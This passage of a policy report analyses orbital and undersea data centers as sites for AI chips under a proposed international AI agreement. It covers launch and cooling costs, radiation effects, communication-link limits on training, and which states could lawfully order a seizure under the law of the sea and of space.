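On 1 December 2026, six days after the FCC's decision, Nvidia announced a computer called Kyber Galaxy, which it is designing with SpaceX. It contains 72 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs and 36 of its Vera central processors, connected to work as one machine. Nvidia says it takes up a third of the space of the equivalent system on the ground, has no cables and can recover from errors caused by charged particles.

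Nvidia supplies only the computer. According to its product page, partners provide the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling, communications and launch. SpaceX plans to put the system into its own satellites. The main purpose is inference, both for users on Earth and for analyzing images from other satellites. Nvidia also wants other space companies to use the system as a reference design, so similar machines could later fly under different owners and governments.

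Kyber Galaxy has not flown. Anews' *Nvidia, SpaceX unveil AI computing system for orbital data centers* (2026) cites a CNBC report that SpaceX would launch it in 2027, but Nvidia's written announcement gave no date. According to Live Trading News, Nvidia also left out the system's mass, power draw and price.

Nvidia has not said how many of these systems each Starmind satellite would carry, but Live Trading News estimates about one. Nvidia's reference design for a data center on land supports 40,000 Rubin GPUs with 100 megawatts, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU including supporting equipment. At that rate, 175 kilowatts is enough for 70 GPUs, close to Kyber Galaxy's 72.

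### How many satellites make a large data center?

With one Kyber Galaxy in each satellite, the number of satellites needed to match a data center with 100,000 GPUs is:

100,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 1,390 satellites

They would draw about 243 megawatts. The fleet would be only an eighth the size of Starlink and 0.14 percent of the number of satellites in SpaceX's license. By the same prospectus figures that gave 17,500 flights for the full constellation, 25 Starship flights could carry it. Each flight would have to carry 100 tonnes of satellites, a payload Starship has not yet taken to orbit. So even if Canales is right that SpaceX will never come close to a million satellites, it might put enough chips in orbit to matter to an agreement.

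The test satellites are far from this scale. With four chips each, like Google's, 100,000 chips would take 25,000 satellites.

A single Starmind satellite would exceed the MIRI draft's threshold. Even if each Rubin GPU were no faster than an H100, one satellite could complete a training run large enough to be banned in a little over five months. The whole fleet of 1,390 could do so in less than three hours if its chips could work together on one run. Linking chips this way is easy inside a building on land but much harder between satellites many kilometers apart.

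### Blue Origin, Aetherflux and other entrants

Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Jeff Bezos, is also working on orbital data centers, according to Forethought. Bezos has said gigawatt-scale data centers will be in space in ten or more years, a longer timetable than SpaceX's. Blue Origin has its own large rocket, New Glenn, so unlike Starcloud it would not have to buy launches from SpaceX. New Glenn can lift 45 tonnes to low orbit, less than half of Starship's intended payload.

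Forethought also names the startup Aetherflux and the space-computing company Ramon.Space. Via Satellite's *Nvidia Launches New Chips for Space Missions* (2026) lists Aetherflux, Axiom Space, Kepler and Starcloud among the companies working with Nvidia. Nvidia had announced an earlier computer for satellites, the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, in March 2026. Some of Nvidia's partners want to build orbital data centers, but others mainly want better processors for satellites with other purposes, so a partnership with Nvidia is weak evidence that a company will put a large stock of AI chips in orbit.

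### Who owns, launches and licenses the satellites?

A government can give orders to companies within its reach, so who owns, launches and licenses an orbital data center matters as much as its altitude.

| Project | Status in December 2026 | Owner | Launch company | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | One H100, launched November 2025 | Starcloud (US) | SpaceX (US) | Not reported |
| Three-Body | 12 satellites in orbit | Chinese, name not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
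| Google's MVP | Four TPUs, launched October 2026 | Google (US) | SpaceX (US) | Not reported |
| Kepler's network | 40 small modules on 10 satellites | Kepler Communications | Not reported | Not reported |
| Suncatcher cluster | Design study for 81 satellites | Google (US) | Not chosen | None reported |
| Starmind | Licensed, none launched | SpaceX (US) | SpaceX (US) | FCC (US) |
| Blue Origin's project | Planned | Blue Origin (US) | Probably Blue Origin (US) | None reported |

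News coverage of the Starcloud and Google satellites does not mention their licenses, but American agencies almost certainly approved the missions, since both companies are American and both used an American rocket. Every project in the table is American except the Chinese constellation and Kepler's small processors. Moving chips from a data center in Texas to one of the American satellites would leave them within the American government's reach.

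SpaceX has unusual control within this group. It launched both American satellites that carry data-center chips, and for Starmind it would own the rockets, the satellites and the Starlink network that carries their data. According to Live Trading News, it merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, so it now develops AI models that could run on the satellites. Leicht's scenario, in which an AI company stops responding to its government, would be most dangerous with an operator like this, because such a company would have few outside suppliers that officials could order to cut it off.

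## How much computing could run out there, for how long and at what cost?

It is physically possible to build an orbital data center as large as the biggest ones on land, but the main obstacle is the price of launching it. Forethought estimates that computing in orbit would cost about as much as on land if launches cost $100 per kilogram, but they now cost about $1,500. An undersea data center needs no rocket and gets its power by cable, so it avoids most of this expense.

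The cost models below compare sites of one gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts. That would power 400,000 Rubin GPUs at the 2.5 kilowatts per chip in Nvidia's reference design.

### Power from near-constant sunlight

A satellite has to generate all its own electricity. In a dawn-dusk orbit it can do so almost without interruption, although at lower altitudes it still passes through Earth's shadow at some times of year. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chain of computers several kilometers long, at an altitude of 1,600 kilometers because that is about the lowest with constant sunlight. Forethought assumes a lower orbit with sunlight 95 percent of the time.

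Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square meter. Panels like those on Starlink satellites turn about 196 watts of that into usable power, after losses from gaps, wiring and heat. Their cheap silicon cells also lose about 8 percent of their output each year, so the operator has to launch extra panels to have enough power in the fifth year. With Forethought's figures, each kilowatt of continuous power requires:

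- Output left after five years: 0.92⁵ = 66 percent
- Panel capacity at launch: 1 ÷ (0.66 × 0.95) = 1.6 kilowatts
- Panel area: 1,600 ÷ 196 = 8 square meters

One gigawatt would therefore need about 8 square kilometers of panels, weighing about 17,600 tonnes. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* gives a smaller area, one square mile (2.6 square kilometers), but that figure is for cells with 30 percent efficiency and includes no margin for wear. For comparison, the International Space Station generates only 0.2 megawatts.

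The same figures show when solar power from orbit becomes competitive. A kilowatt's worth of panels costs $1,198 and weighs 17.56 kilograms. On land, a kilowatt of continuous power from solar panels, batteries and a backup gas turbine costs about $5,590. The two are equal when:

launch price = ($5,590 − $1,198) ÷ 17.56 kg = $250 per kilogram

At $1,500 per kilogram, a kilowatt in orbit costs about $27,500, five times as much as on land. Even the $250 figure understates the relative cost of orbit, because it spreads the full price of the equipment on land over five years, although much of that equipment would last far longer. Forethought avoids this problem in its estimates of total cost by spreading the cost of buildings and power plants on land over 20 years.

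### Getting rid of heat

On Earth, air or water carries heat away from a data center. In a vacuum, a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that each square meter of a surface radiates:

P = εσT⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvins and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, is the heat the surface radiates as a fraction of what an ideal radiator would emit at the same temperature, so it can be at most 1. Because the heat radiated rises with the fourth power of temperature, a slightly warmer radiator sheds much more heat.

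Forethought applies the law to a flat panel coated in white paint with an emissivity of 0.92. The panel radiates from both sides but also absorbs some sunlight and some heat from Earth. At 20°C, or 293.15 kelvins, each square meter performs as follows:

- Radiated: 2 × 0.92 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 293.15⁴ = 770 watts
- Absorbed: 137 watts
- Net heat removed: 633 watts

A megawatt of computing would need 1,580 square meters of radiator panels at 20°C, or 1,155 square meters at 40°C, when each square meter removes 866 watts. A Starmind satellite with 175 kilowatts of computing would need about 276 square meters at 20°C, slightly more than a tennis court. In either case the radiators are much smaller than the solar panels.

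Forethought assumes that the paint absorbs only 9 percent of Earth's infrared radiation, but a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. Correcting this would lower the net figure by about 48 watts. On the other hand, Forethought assumes that the Sun shines directly on one face of the panel, and an operator could avoid most of that heat by turning the panel edge-on.

Critics of orbital data centers often cite the size of the radiators they would need. The Next Web says cooling a megawatt at 20°C would take about 1,200 square meters of radiator, and Saxena gives almost the same figure, 13,000 square feet. Both are smaller than Forethought's figure for that temperature because they match an ideal radiator that absorbs no heat. Tokos cites scientists who calculated that a single orbital data center would need 2.15 million square feet. She does not give the data center's power, but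 by Forethought's figures that area would cool about 126 megawatts at 20°C.

The main disagreement is about how much the radiators would weigh. Radiators on the International Space Station remove about 13 watts per kilogram, whereas Forethought expects carbon-fiber panels to remove 175 to 360. At those rates, the radiators for one gigawatt would weigh 2,800 to 5,700 tonnes, compared with 77,000 tonnes at the station's rate. Part of the improvement comes from running the panels warmer than the station does. NASA's ground tests of carbon-composite radiators suggest about 90 watts per kilogram, but nobody has flown a radiator with the performance Forethought assumes at close to this size.

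Forethought puts radiators at 2 to 4.5 percent of an orbital data center's total cost. The University of Virginia study cites an estimate that heat rejection would account for more than a third of operating costs. Forethought calculates that radiators no better than the 1990s design would add over $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, and about $50 billion per gigawatt at today's price, which is six times higher.

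The hardware flown so far does not settle how much computing could run in orbit, for how long or at what cost. The chips on Google's test satellite have to stop and cool off after about 15 minutes, but the satellite is a small experiment, not a model of a finished data center.

### Radiation

Charged particles in orbit can destroy a chip over the years by building up electric charge in its insulating layers. A single particle can also flip a bit and corrupt a number without damaging the hardware.

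To measure both effects, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put one of Google's Trillium TPUs and its host server in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. They estimated that a chip in their planned orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum, would absorb about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 rad in five years. The chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, nearly three times the five-year dose. One chip absorbed 15,000 rad, 20 times the five-year dose, without permanent failure from the accumulated radiation.

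That is a comfortable margin at Google's altitude of 650 kilometers, although the evidence comes from very few chips. The margin shrinks at higher altitudes. Forethought puts the dose at 800 kilometers at 1,000 to 2,000 rad a year, so the memory could start to falter within two years. Starmind's licensed orbits go up to 1,002 kilometers. Bargatin and colleagues chose 1,600 kilometers for its constant sunlight, and they expect about 1,000 rad a year there even behind 20 millimeters of water and aluminum. Thicker shielding is affordable, however. Forethought estimates that, at $500 per kilogram, launching a 20-millimeter shell around a satellite would cost about $200,000, compared with about $9 million for the chips it protects.

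Flipped bits are a bigger problem for training than for inference. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found about one silent error, which corrupts a result without warning, for every 17 rad of radiation. In orbit, that would be about nine per chip each year. A chip answering one query a second would get about one answer in 3 million wrong, which the researchers consider probably acceptable. But a training run on 100,000 chips would have a silent error about every 36 seconds, and each error could spread through the shared calculation.

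The tests also halted about once every 44 rad because of a memory error that the hardware could not correct. At the same dose rate, a run on 100,000 chips would have one of these errors about every 90 seconds. Google's measurement implies more than three uncorrectable errors per chip each year, while Forethought estimates only 0.01 to 0.1. Developers can save a run's progress and restart it after an error, but they would need better protection than this before training on a very large number of chips in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect on training requires further study.

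### Why slow links make training difficult

Commercial laser links between satellites carry up to about 100 gigabits a second. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that each link in their tight cluster would need about 10 terabits a second, or 100 times as much. They propose sending 24 colors of light down each beam, with each color carrying 400 gigabits a second. In the laboratory, they sent 800 gigabits a second in each direction across a short gap.

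A simple example shows why the links matter. After each step of a training run, the chips have to combine their corrections to the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, one full set of corrections is 16 trillion bits:

- At 100 gigabits a second: 160 seconds
- At 10 terabits a second: 1.6 seconds

Over 100,000 steps, the exchanges would take about 185 days on the slower link and less than two days on the faster one. These figures are not predictions, because developers have ways to send less data, but the slower link would still take about a hundred times as long to send the same amount.

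Inference needs far less communication between satellites, so Bargatin and colleagues designed their data center for it. Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026) did the same in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*. In their design, 512 neighboring panels, each with a kilowatt of computing power, would run one large language model together and serve 256 users at once. A round trip between the ground and low Earth orbit adds a delay of only 25 to 60 milliseconds, according to Saxena.

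The University of Virginia study concludes the opposite, that training and large simulations will come first because they can tolerate delays. They can tolerate delays between the satellite and the ground, but the hard part of training is the traffic among the chips. The study's argument works best for training jobs small enough to fit on one satellite.

Anyone who seized a spread-out constellation would get thousands of fast computers that could not easily work together. At H100 speeds, a single Starmind satellite could pass the MIRI draft's limit in about five months but would need about 44 years to reach 10^26 operations. This gives some protection against a breakout by training.

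A tight cluster of satellites like Google's would remove much of the protection. Parties to an agreement could therefore allow only satellites with slow links, but they would give up useful computing. Better software could also weaken the protection, since researchers are working on ways to train with less communication. A seizer who already has a finished model could run copies of it on separate satellites without fast links.

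### Chips that nobody can replace

A chip that fails in orbit stays where it is, and the solar panels and radiators that served it go to waste. Forethought assumes that 9 percent of the working chips fail each year:

- Still working after five years: (1 − 0.09)⁵ = 0.91⁵ = 62.4 percent
- Lost: 37.6 percent, or about 38 percent

About 27 of the 72 GPUs in a Starmind satellite would fail by the end of its life. To allow for this, Forethought adds 38 percent to the cost of launch and everything else except the chips.

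The 9 percent comes from a cluster of 16,384 H100s on land, where Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days. Counting all of those failures gives a rate of about 17 percent a year, so the lower figure presumably leaves out faults that would not have lost Meta a GPU. At 17 percent, an orbital data center would lose about 61 percent of its chips in five years. The rate in orbit could be higher or lower, because satellites avoid dust and humidity but are exposed to radiation and, in some orbits, repeated heating and cooling. Natick's servers failed less often when nobody could touch them, but they were ordinary servers, not AI chips.

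The operator also has to replace whole satellites. Forethought assumes a working life of five years, after which the chips are obsolete and the solar cells have lost a third of their output. For a fleet of 1,390 Starmind satellites carrying 100,000 GPUs, that means launching about 280 replacements a year, plus more to make up for failed chips. This would take 5 Starship flights a year at the satellite weight implied by SpaceX's prospectus, or 13 at the weight implied by Forethought's estimates.

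Without new launches, a seized fleet would slowly lose its value. After a year, 91 percent of the chips would still work, and after five years the satellites themselves would be wearing out. That would frustrate a government that hoped to keep the computing power for a decade, but it would hardly affect a breakout, because only about 0.3 percent of the chips would fail in the 12 days that 100,000 H100s would need to perform 10^26 operations.

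### When could launches become cheap?

Forethought's hopes for cheap launches rest on Starship, because SpaceX designed both of its stages for reuse. The lower stage is a booster called Super Heavy, and the upper stage, called the Ship, carries the cargo to orbit. Forethought estimates how much a launch would cost SpaceX, assuming that each rocket costs $90 million to build:

| Flights per booster | Flights per Ship | Cost per flight | Payload | Cost per kilogram |
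|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $95 million | 200 tonnes | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $41 million | 180 tonnes | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $14 million | 150 tonnes | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | 150 tonnes | $51 |
| 100 | 100 | $2.9 million | 150 tonnes | $19 |

An outside customer would pay more than this. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite estimates that SpaceX's profit margin may be as high as 75 percent, which would make the price four times the cost and raise the $93 in the third row to $372. SpaceX could launch its own satellites at cost, but a coalition of governments buying launches might not get the same terms.

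Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, when it released 26 Starlink satellites. On the next flight, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026), the Ship spent more than 20 hours in orbit and returned to Texas on 14 November, where the launch tower caught it. No Ship had been caught before. SpaceX had also hoped to catch the booster, but it broke off its return and exploded over the Gulf, as Engadget's *SpaceX successfully catches Starship after launch for the first time* (2026) reports. The company has caught and reflown boosters of an earlier version, but it has yet to show that it can refurbish a Ship and fly it again quickly, as Techno-Science's *Historic* (2026) points out. All the prices below $200 in the table depend on that.

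Starship also has to fly far more often. NextLiftoff's *Starship launch schedule* counted three launches in 2026 before the November flight, which made four. Google's forecast of $200 per kilogram by about 2035 requires about 180 a year. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues base that forecast on SpaceX's history, in which the price fell by about 20 percent each time the total mass launched doubled. They start from Falcon Heavy, at $1,800 per kilogram after about 400 tonnes, and add 370,000 tonnes:

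- Number of doublings: log₂(370,000 ÷ 400) ≈ 9.9
- Price: $1,800 × 0.8^9.9 ≈ $200 per kilogram

With only 104,000 tonnes, the same calculation gives about $300. The researchers warn that the result is very sensitive to the starting point. The calculation also assumes that a pattern from SpaceX's smaller rockets will hold for a completely different rocket.

Competitors cannot fill the gap now. On 15 November a Vulcan rocket, built by United Launch Alliance, failed ten minutes into its flight and destroyed 40 of Amazon's internet satellites. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Leo Loses 40 Satellites as Vulcan Rocket Fails* (2026) reports that the investigation could ground Vulcan for months. Early findings point to the fuel supply for its two main engines, according to BGR's *Amazon Lost 40 Leo Satellites During This Failed Rocket Launch* (2026). Blue Origin makes those engines, and its New Glenn rocket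 had not flown since it exploded on the launchpad in May. China does not expect its Long March 9, a rocket in Starship's class, to fly before 2030.

SpaceX paused Florida launches of its older rocket, the Falcon 9, for at least six weeks from 20 October to make room for Starship. Tom Stroup, president of the Satellite Industry Association, told Saxena that orbital computing could easily take up all the available launch capacity.

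### What a gigawatt would cost

Forethought compared the cost of building and running one gigawatt of computing for five years in different locations. Each total includes the same $25.6 billion for computing hardware. The last row is a separate estimate based on today's launch price, explained below.

| Site | Launch price per kilogram | Five-year cost | Compared with the grid on land |
|---|---|---|---|
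| Land, connected to the grid | – | $37.6 billion | – |
| Land, solar with backup gas | – | $36.8 billion | $0.8 billion less |
| Orbit, bullish | $50 | $30.3 billion | $7.3 billion less |
| Orbit, median | $100 | $35.0 billion | $2.6 billion less |
| Orbit, conservative | $250 | $48.2 billion | $10.6 billion more |
| Orbit, today's launch price | $1,500 | About $100 billion | About $62 billion more |

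The $100 and $50 rows assume lighter equipment as well as cheaper launches, with servers that weigh 17 and 54 percent less, respectively, than those used on land.

Forethought did not publish a total for today's price, but its other figures allow an estimate. In its slower scenario for the growth of orbital computing, 1,095 Starship flights carry 150 tonnes each and put about 4 gigawatts in orbit:

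- Mass per gigawatt: 1,095 × 150 ÷ 4 ≈ 41,000 tonnes
- Launch cost at $1,500 per kilogram: about $62 billion
- Launch cost at $250 per kilogram: about $10 billion

If the conservative data center has the same mass, everything except launch costs about $38 billion, almost exactly the price of the site on land. Launch adds $62 billion, for a total of about $100 billion. On these assumptions, launch accounts for nearly all of the cost difference between orbit and land.

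Andrew McCalip's model, which the University of Virginia study describes, is much more pessimistic. He estimates that one gigawatt, excluding the computing hardware, would cost $135.6 billion in orbit and $16.6 billion on land over five years, assuming a launch price of $1,600 per kilogram. Even at $1 per kilogram, the orbital data center would cost $58.9 billion, more than three times as much as the one on land.

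The two models give similar masses. The drop from $135.6 billion to $58.9 billion implies about 48,000 tonnes, compared with Forethought's 41,000. But McCalip's satellites are far more expensive, because he assumes $22 per watt for the hardware, based on current Starlink satellites, and sunlight only 60 percent of the time. A dawn-dusk orbit would largely solve the sunlight problem, but the satellites would still have to be much cheaper. In his model, orbit becomes slightly cheaper than land, at $15.4 billion, only if launches fall to $30 per kilogram, hardware costs less than half as much, the satellites produce nearly three times as much power per kilogram, and chips almost never fail.

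Lighter satellites would lower launch costs even at today's prices per kilogram. Gaalema and colleagues propose panels that combine solar cells on the front, chips in the middle and a radiator on the back. A single Starship could carry a 150-tonne satellite made of 16,000 such panels, with 16 megawatts of computing. At that ratio, a gigawatt of computing would weigh about 9,400 tonnes and cost about $14 billion to launch at $1,500 per kilogram. But the design depends on custom versions of all the main components, which nobody has developed yet.

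SpaceX's own figures are almost as ambitious. The estimate of 17,500 Starship flights for a million satellites implies that each satellite would weigh about 1.75 tonnes, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, including its computer and radiators. That is less than the 17.6 kilograms per kilowatt that Forethought's model assumes for Starlink-type solar panels alone.

SpaceX warned investors in the filing for its stock market listing that its orbital data centers rely on unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability," The Next Web reports. Companies routinely include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one does not mean that SpaceX expects to fail. But just three months before the filing, Elon Musk had said that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years.

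Forethought expects orbit to hold no meaningful share of AI computing before 2030. Its fast scenario, with up to 100 gigawatts in orbit by the end of 2030, requires more than 10,000 launches in 2028. Under the current limit of 145 Starship launches a year, SpaceX could add only about half a gigawatt annually.

### The simpler economics of the seabed

An undersea data center avoids nearly all of these problems. Power arrives by cable, so the operator does not have to launch a power plant. Water shields the chips from cosmic radiation, and optical fibers can carry as much data as they do on land. For training, the operator could fill a vessel with tightly connected chips or run many fibers between neighboring vessels.

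Cooling is easy underwater. The Lingang data center removes each megawatt of heat with about 50 liters of seawater a second, whereas in orbit the same amount of heat requires more than a thousand square meters of radiators.

Undersea data centers can be repaired, but slowly. Northern Isles drew 240 kilowatts, so a one-gigawatt data center would need about 4,200 vessels of its size. If lifting a vessel takes one day and lowering it takes another, servicing all of them once a year would occupy 23 barges full time, even if the sea were always calm. Larger vessels would reduce the number of trips. An operator who left the vessels alone for five years, as Microsoft planned, would lose 38 percent of the chips at Forethought's failure rate, the same share as in orbit. But the operator could then lift the vessels, replace the chips and reuse the steel shells, cables and pumps.

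Reliable costs are hard to find. Lingang's planned investment of $223 million for a planned 24 megawatts works out to roughly $9.3 billion per gigawatt, compared with $12.5 billion per gigawatt for building a data center on land in McCalip's model. But if the $223 million paid only for the first phase of 2.3 megawatts, the price would be about $97 billion per gigawatt, which would reflect the expense of a small demonstration more than the cost of undersea data centers in general. It is also unclear whether the investment included the servers.

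The lower figure fits the claim by Project Natick's leader that the seabed could be cheaper than land. Neither the figure nor the claim applies to the deep ocean, where a site would cost more, though how much more is unknown.

### The premium for siting alone

Suppose the parties to an agreement wanted to move 100,000 Rubin GPUs, or a quarter of a gigawatt, out of a host state's reach. Compared with a site on land that uses the grid, the extra cost over five years would be:

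- Orbit at $1,500 per kilogram: about $15 billion
- Orbit at $250 per kilogram: about $2.7 billion
- Orbit in McCalip's model: about $30 billion
- Shallow seabed: possibly nothing, if Lingang's lower figure holds

The computing hardware costs about $6.4 billion, and at today's launch price the coalition would pay more than twice that to put it in orbit. It would pay again every five years, when the satellites wore out. These figures assume new equipment designed for orbit. Chips already in data centers on land would need new boards, cooling and shielding before launch.

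Even with enough money, the chips could not be put in orbit within the 120 days that the MIRI draft allows for gathering them. At 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt, launching the 100,000 GPUs would take about 68 Starship flights, and Starship had flown only 15 times by mid-November 2026. The first sites under an agreement would therefore have to be on land or close to shore, and orbital sites could possibly be added later.

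Forethought estimates that the premium would disappear if launches fell to $100 per kilogram. Companies would then have their own reasons to move to orbit, and the coalition would have to decide whether to allow chips there rather than whether to pay for them.

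## Which state could lawfully order a seizure?

Chips on the seabed or in orbit are hard to reach, but some state can still give orders to the company that runs them. For a site near a coast, that is the coastal state, and for a satellite, it is mainly the state that registered it.

Here, an order is lawful if a state has the authority to give it under its own law and under the general law of the sea or of space. A lawful order could still break an AI agreement. If a member of the MIRI draft treaty ordered a company to start a banned training run, other members could accuse that government of a violation, but its own courts might enforce the order. In American courts, for example, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty.

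### Within 12 nautical miles of the coast

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) divides the sea into zones, and the coastal state's powers shrink with distance from land. States measure the zones from a baseline, which is normally the low-water line along the coast. The coastal state has sovereignty over the territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the baseline, and over the air above it and the seabed below. Foreign ships may pass through, but nobody may install servers there without the state's permission. The state has even more control over its internal waters, which lie on the landward side of the baseline. The United States has not ratified the convention, but it accepts most of these rules as customary law and claims zones of the same width.

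Microsoft's and HiCloud's undersea sites have all been in waters like these. The bay around the Hainan site may even count as internal waters. It does if it cuts deeply enough into the coast and its mouth is no more than 24 nautical miles wide.

Sutton (2026), in *Offshore Data Centre*, located the Lingang platform in satellite images. The coordinates are landward of the baseline China draws through its outlying islands, so under Chinese law the servers are in internal waters. Other governments dispute some of China's baselines, but even without those baselines the site would be in the territorial sea, because it is about 5.4 nautical miles offshore.

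A host state can apply its whole legal system to a data center under ten meters of water, just as China can to one in a building in Shanghai.

### Is a data center an "installation"?

Beyond the territorial sea is the exclusive economic zone (EEZ), which extends up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) from the baseline. The coastal state is not sovereign there and has only specified rights. Its power over a data center depends on Article 60, which gives it the exclusive right to authorize and regulate the construction, operation and use of:

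- artificial islands
- installations and structures for economic purposes
- installations and structures that may interfere with its rights in the zone

It also has exclusive jurisdiction over them.

The convention does not define "installation". *Artificial Islands, Installations and Structures* (Oude Elferink, 2013), an entry in an encyclopedia of international law, recounts that negotiators tried several times to agree on a definition and failed. It does distinguish an artificial island, which is land that people have piled up above the high-tide line, from an installation, which can be entirely under water. Ships, cables and pipelines have their own rules. A sealed vessel that stays on the seabed for years fits "installation" better than any of the other terms.

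A company that sells computing also has an economic purpose. Article 60 covers the uses of the zone in Article 56 and "other economic purposes", a phrase that would add little if it meant only the same uses again. The company's lawyers might object that the coastal state's economic rights concern only the zone's own resources, such as fish, minerals and wind, and that a data center is merely located there. That objection is weak given the wording of Article 60, and a data center that runs on offshore wind and is cooled with seawater uses the zone's resources anyway.

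A site that governments built for an AI agreement could be harder to classify. If a coalition stationed a vessel carrying chips 100 nautical miles off Portugal, used the chips only for safety research and sold no computing, it could argue that the purpose was security. Portugal would then have to show that the vessel might interfere with its rights, for example by blocking a fishing ground. Oude Elferink discusses the same problem for military devices and finds that this test leaves the coastal state some discretion.

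If neither argument settled the matter, Article 59 would apply. It covers rights that the convention does not assign to any state, and it calls for an equitable solution that considers the interests of both sides and of the international community. *Resolving Conflicts Regarding Unattributed Rights and Jurisdiction in the Exclusive Economic Zone* counts military activities and maritime security among these unassigned subjects. The coalition could avoid the argument by getting Portugal's written promise to leave the site alone. The site's legal protection would then come from that promise, and Portugal could make the same promise for a building in Lisbon.

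An owner might argue that Article 60 does not apply to a floating data center because it is a ship. The flag state, the country where a ship is registered, has exclusive jurisdiction over the ship on the high seas and largely keeps that jurisdiction in another country's EEZ. According to Oude Elferink, the classification of floating equipment can depend on whether it moves under its own power, how it operates and what activity the law is regulating. The owner would have a weak case that a barge of servers towed into place and moored for ten years is a ship.

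Calling the vessel part of a submarine cable would not protect it much better. All states may lay cables across another state's continental shelf, the seabed that extends from its coast, but a container of computers does far more than carry a signal. The coastal state may also set conditions for any cable that enters its territory or territorial sea.

Moving a data center just past the 200-mile line would not necessarily remove it from the coastal state's jurisdiction. Some continental shelves extend farther, and Article 80 applies the rules of Article 60 to installations on the shelf. The coastal state could therefore still regulate a commercial data center on that part of the seabed, even though the water above it would be high seas.

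### Beyond the reach of any coastal state

No state may claim sovereignty over the high seas. Article 87 lets every state build installations there, as long as international law permits them and the builder has due regard for other states' interests. These installations have no detailed rules like those for the EEZ. Oude Elferink suggests using Article 60, along with the rules for seabed mining equipment, as a starting point for working out what "due regard" requires.

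The convention also has no general rule about who has jurisdiction over a fixed installation on the high seas. Article 109 suggests that registration could matter, because it lets several states prosecute a pirate broadcaster, including "the State of registry of the installation". A state that registered or authorized a data center would have a good claim to jurisdiction. In any case, the state where the operator is based could give orders to the company.

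The seabed beyond every continental shelf is called the Area. It is the "common heritage of mankind", and no state, company or person may appropriate any part of it. The International Seabed Authority's powers there cover the exploration and exploitation of minerals. A data center extracts no minerals, so the authority has no clear power to license or close one. A critic could argue that a permanent vessel appropriates the seabed beneath it, but the owner could reply that telegraph and internet cables have lain on the deep seabed for more than a century without being treated as territorial claims.

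A site in the Area would have no host state in the usual sense, but its owner would still have a nationality. Its cable would also have to come ashore in some country, whose government could regulate the cable station. The site would be in water thousands of meters deep, whereas HiCloud works at 35 meters or less.

An owner might try to found a new state. International Law Blog's *Floating Sovereign Tech Island Paradises* (2023) considers whether floating clusters of AI computers on the high seas could become sovereign, starting from the law on artificial islands. That law gives the owner little help because an artificial island has no territorial sea of its own. One company has tried to run a data center in a self-declared state at sea.

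### Sealand and HavenCo

*Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) describes how Roy Bates, a former British army major, ran a pirate radio station from an abandoned wartime fort off the English coast. The fort was a mile and a half from land, inside the three-mile territorial sea that Britain then claimed, and in 1966 a court fined him £100 for illegal broadcasting. Bates moved to Roughs Tower, another fort about seven miles out, and declared it the Principality of Sealand. In 1968 a British court acquitted him of firearms charges because the fort was outside British waters.

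In 2000, a group of American entrepreneurs founded HavenCo and installed servers on Sealand. They planned to host material that was illegal elsewhere, such as online casinos, and to store corporate records where no court could subpoena them.

Britain extended its territorial sea to 12 nautical miles in 1987, which put Sealand in British waters. When the servers arrived 13 years later, the platform's location no longer offered the protection it had given Bates. A data center that relies on being just outside a legal boundary can lose its protection if the boundary changes.

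Britain did not need to raid the platform, because Grimmelmann finds that the collapse of internet companies after 2000 did more to cut Sealand's network links than any government did. When HavenCo's business faltered, Sealand allegedly nationalized the company. In Grimmelmann's view, HavenCo failed because it had too little law. It had relied on Sealand to keep other governments away, but it had no independent court to protect it from Sealand.

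HavenCo was a small, eccentric business and its nationalization is only alleged, so the case cannot establish a general rule. It still illustrates a danger of moving chips from a powerful host state to a tiny one. The tiny state may be easier to resist by force, but it may also have weaker courts and fewer people who can refuse an order. Control of Sealand depended on physical possession. A German lawyer seized the platform in 1978, and Bates took it back by helicopter a few days later.

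### Who has authority over a satellite?

Under Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, no state can acquire territory in space by claiming sovereignty over it, using it or occupying it. A satellite passes over dozens of countries a day without coming under their territorial control. Giannoni-Crystal (2026) points out in *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?* that this does not exclude laws based on something other than territory. Three articles of the treaty provide other bases.

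Under Article VI, states are responsible for what their companies do in space, and "the appropriate State Party" must authorize and continuously supervise those activities. The treaty does not define "appropriate", but the state where the company is based is the usual candidate. Sharma's essay in JURIST mistakenly assigns this duty to the launching state, which Article VI does not mention. If an international organization carries out the activity, the organization and its member states share responsibility for complying with the treaty.

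Article VII makes each launching state liable for damage that the satellite causes to another state or its people. A state is a launching state if it launches the satellite, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, so one satellite can have several launching states.

Article VIII matters most for seizure because it leaves jurisdiction and control over a satellite with the state of registry, the launching state that has entered the satellite in its register. Jurisdiction is the legal authority to make and enforce rules for the satellite. It is separate from ownership, which does not change when an object goes into space, under the wording reproduced in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*. If the United States registered a Starmind satellite, it would have jurisdiction over the satellite, but SpaceX would still own it. If part of the satellite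 came down in another country, that country would have to return it to the United States.

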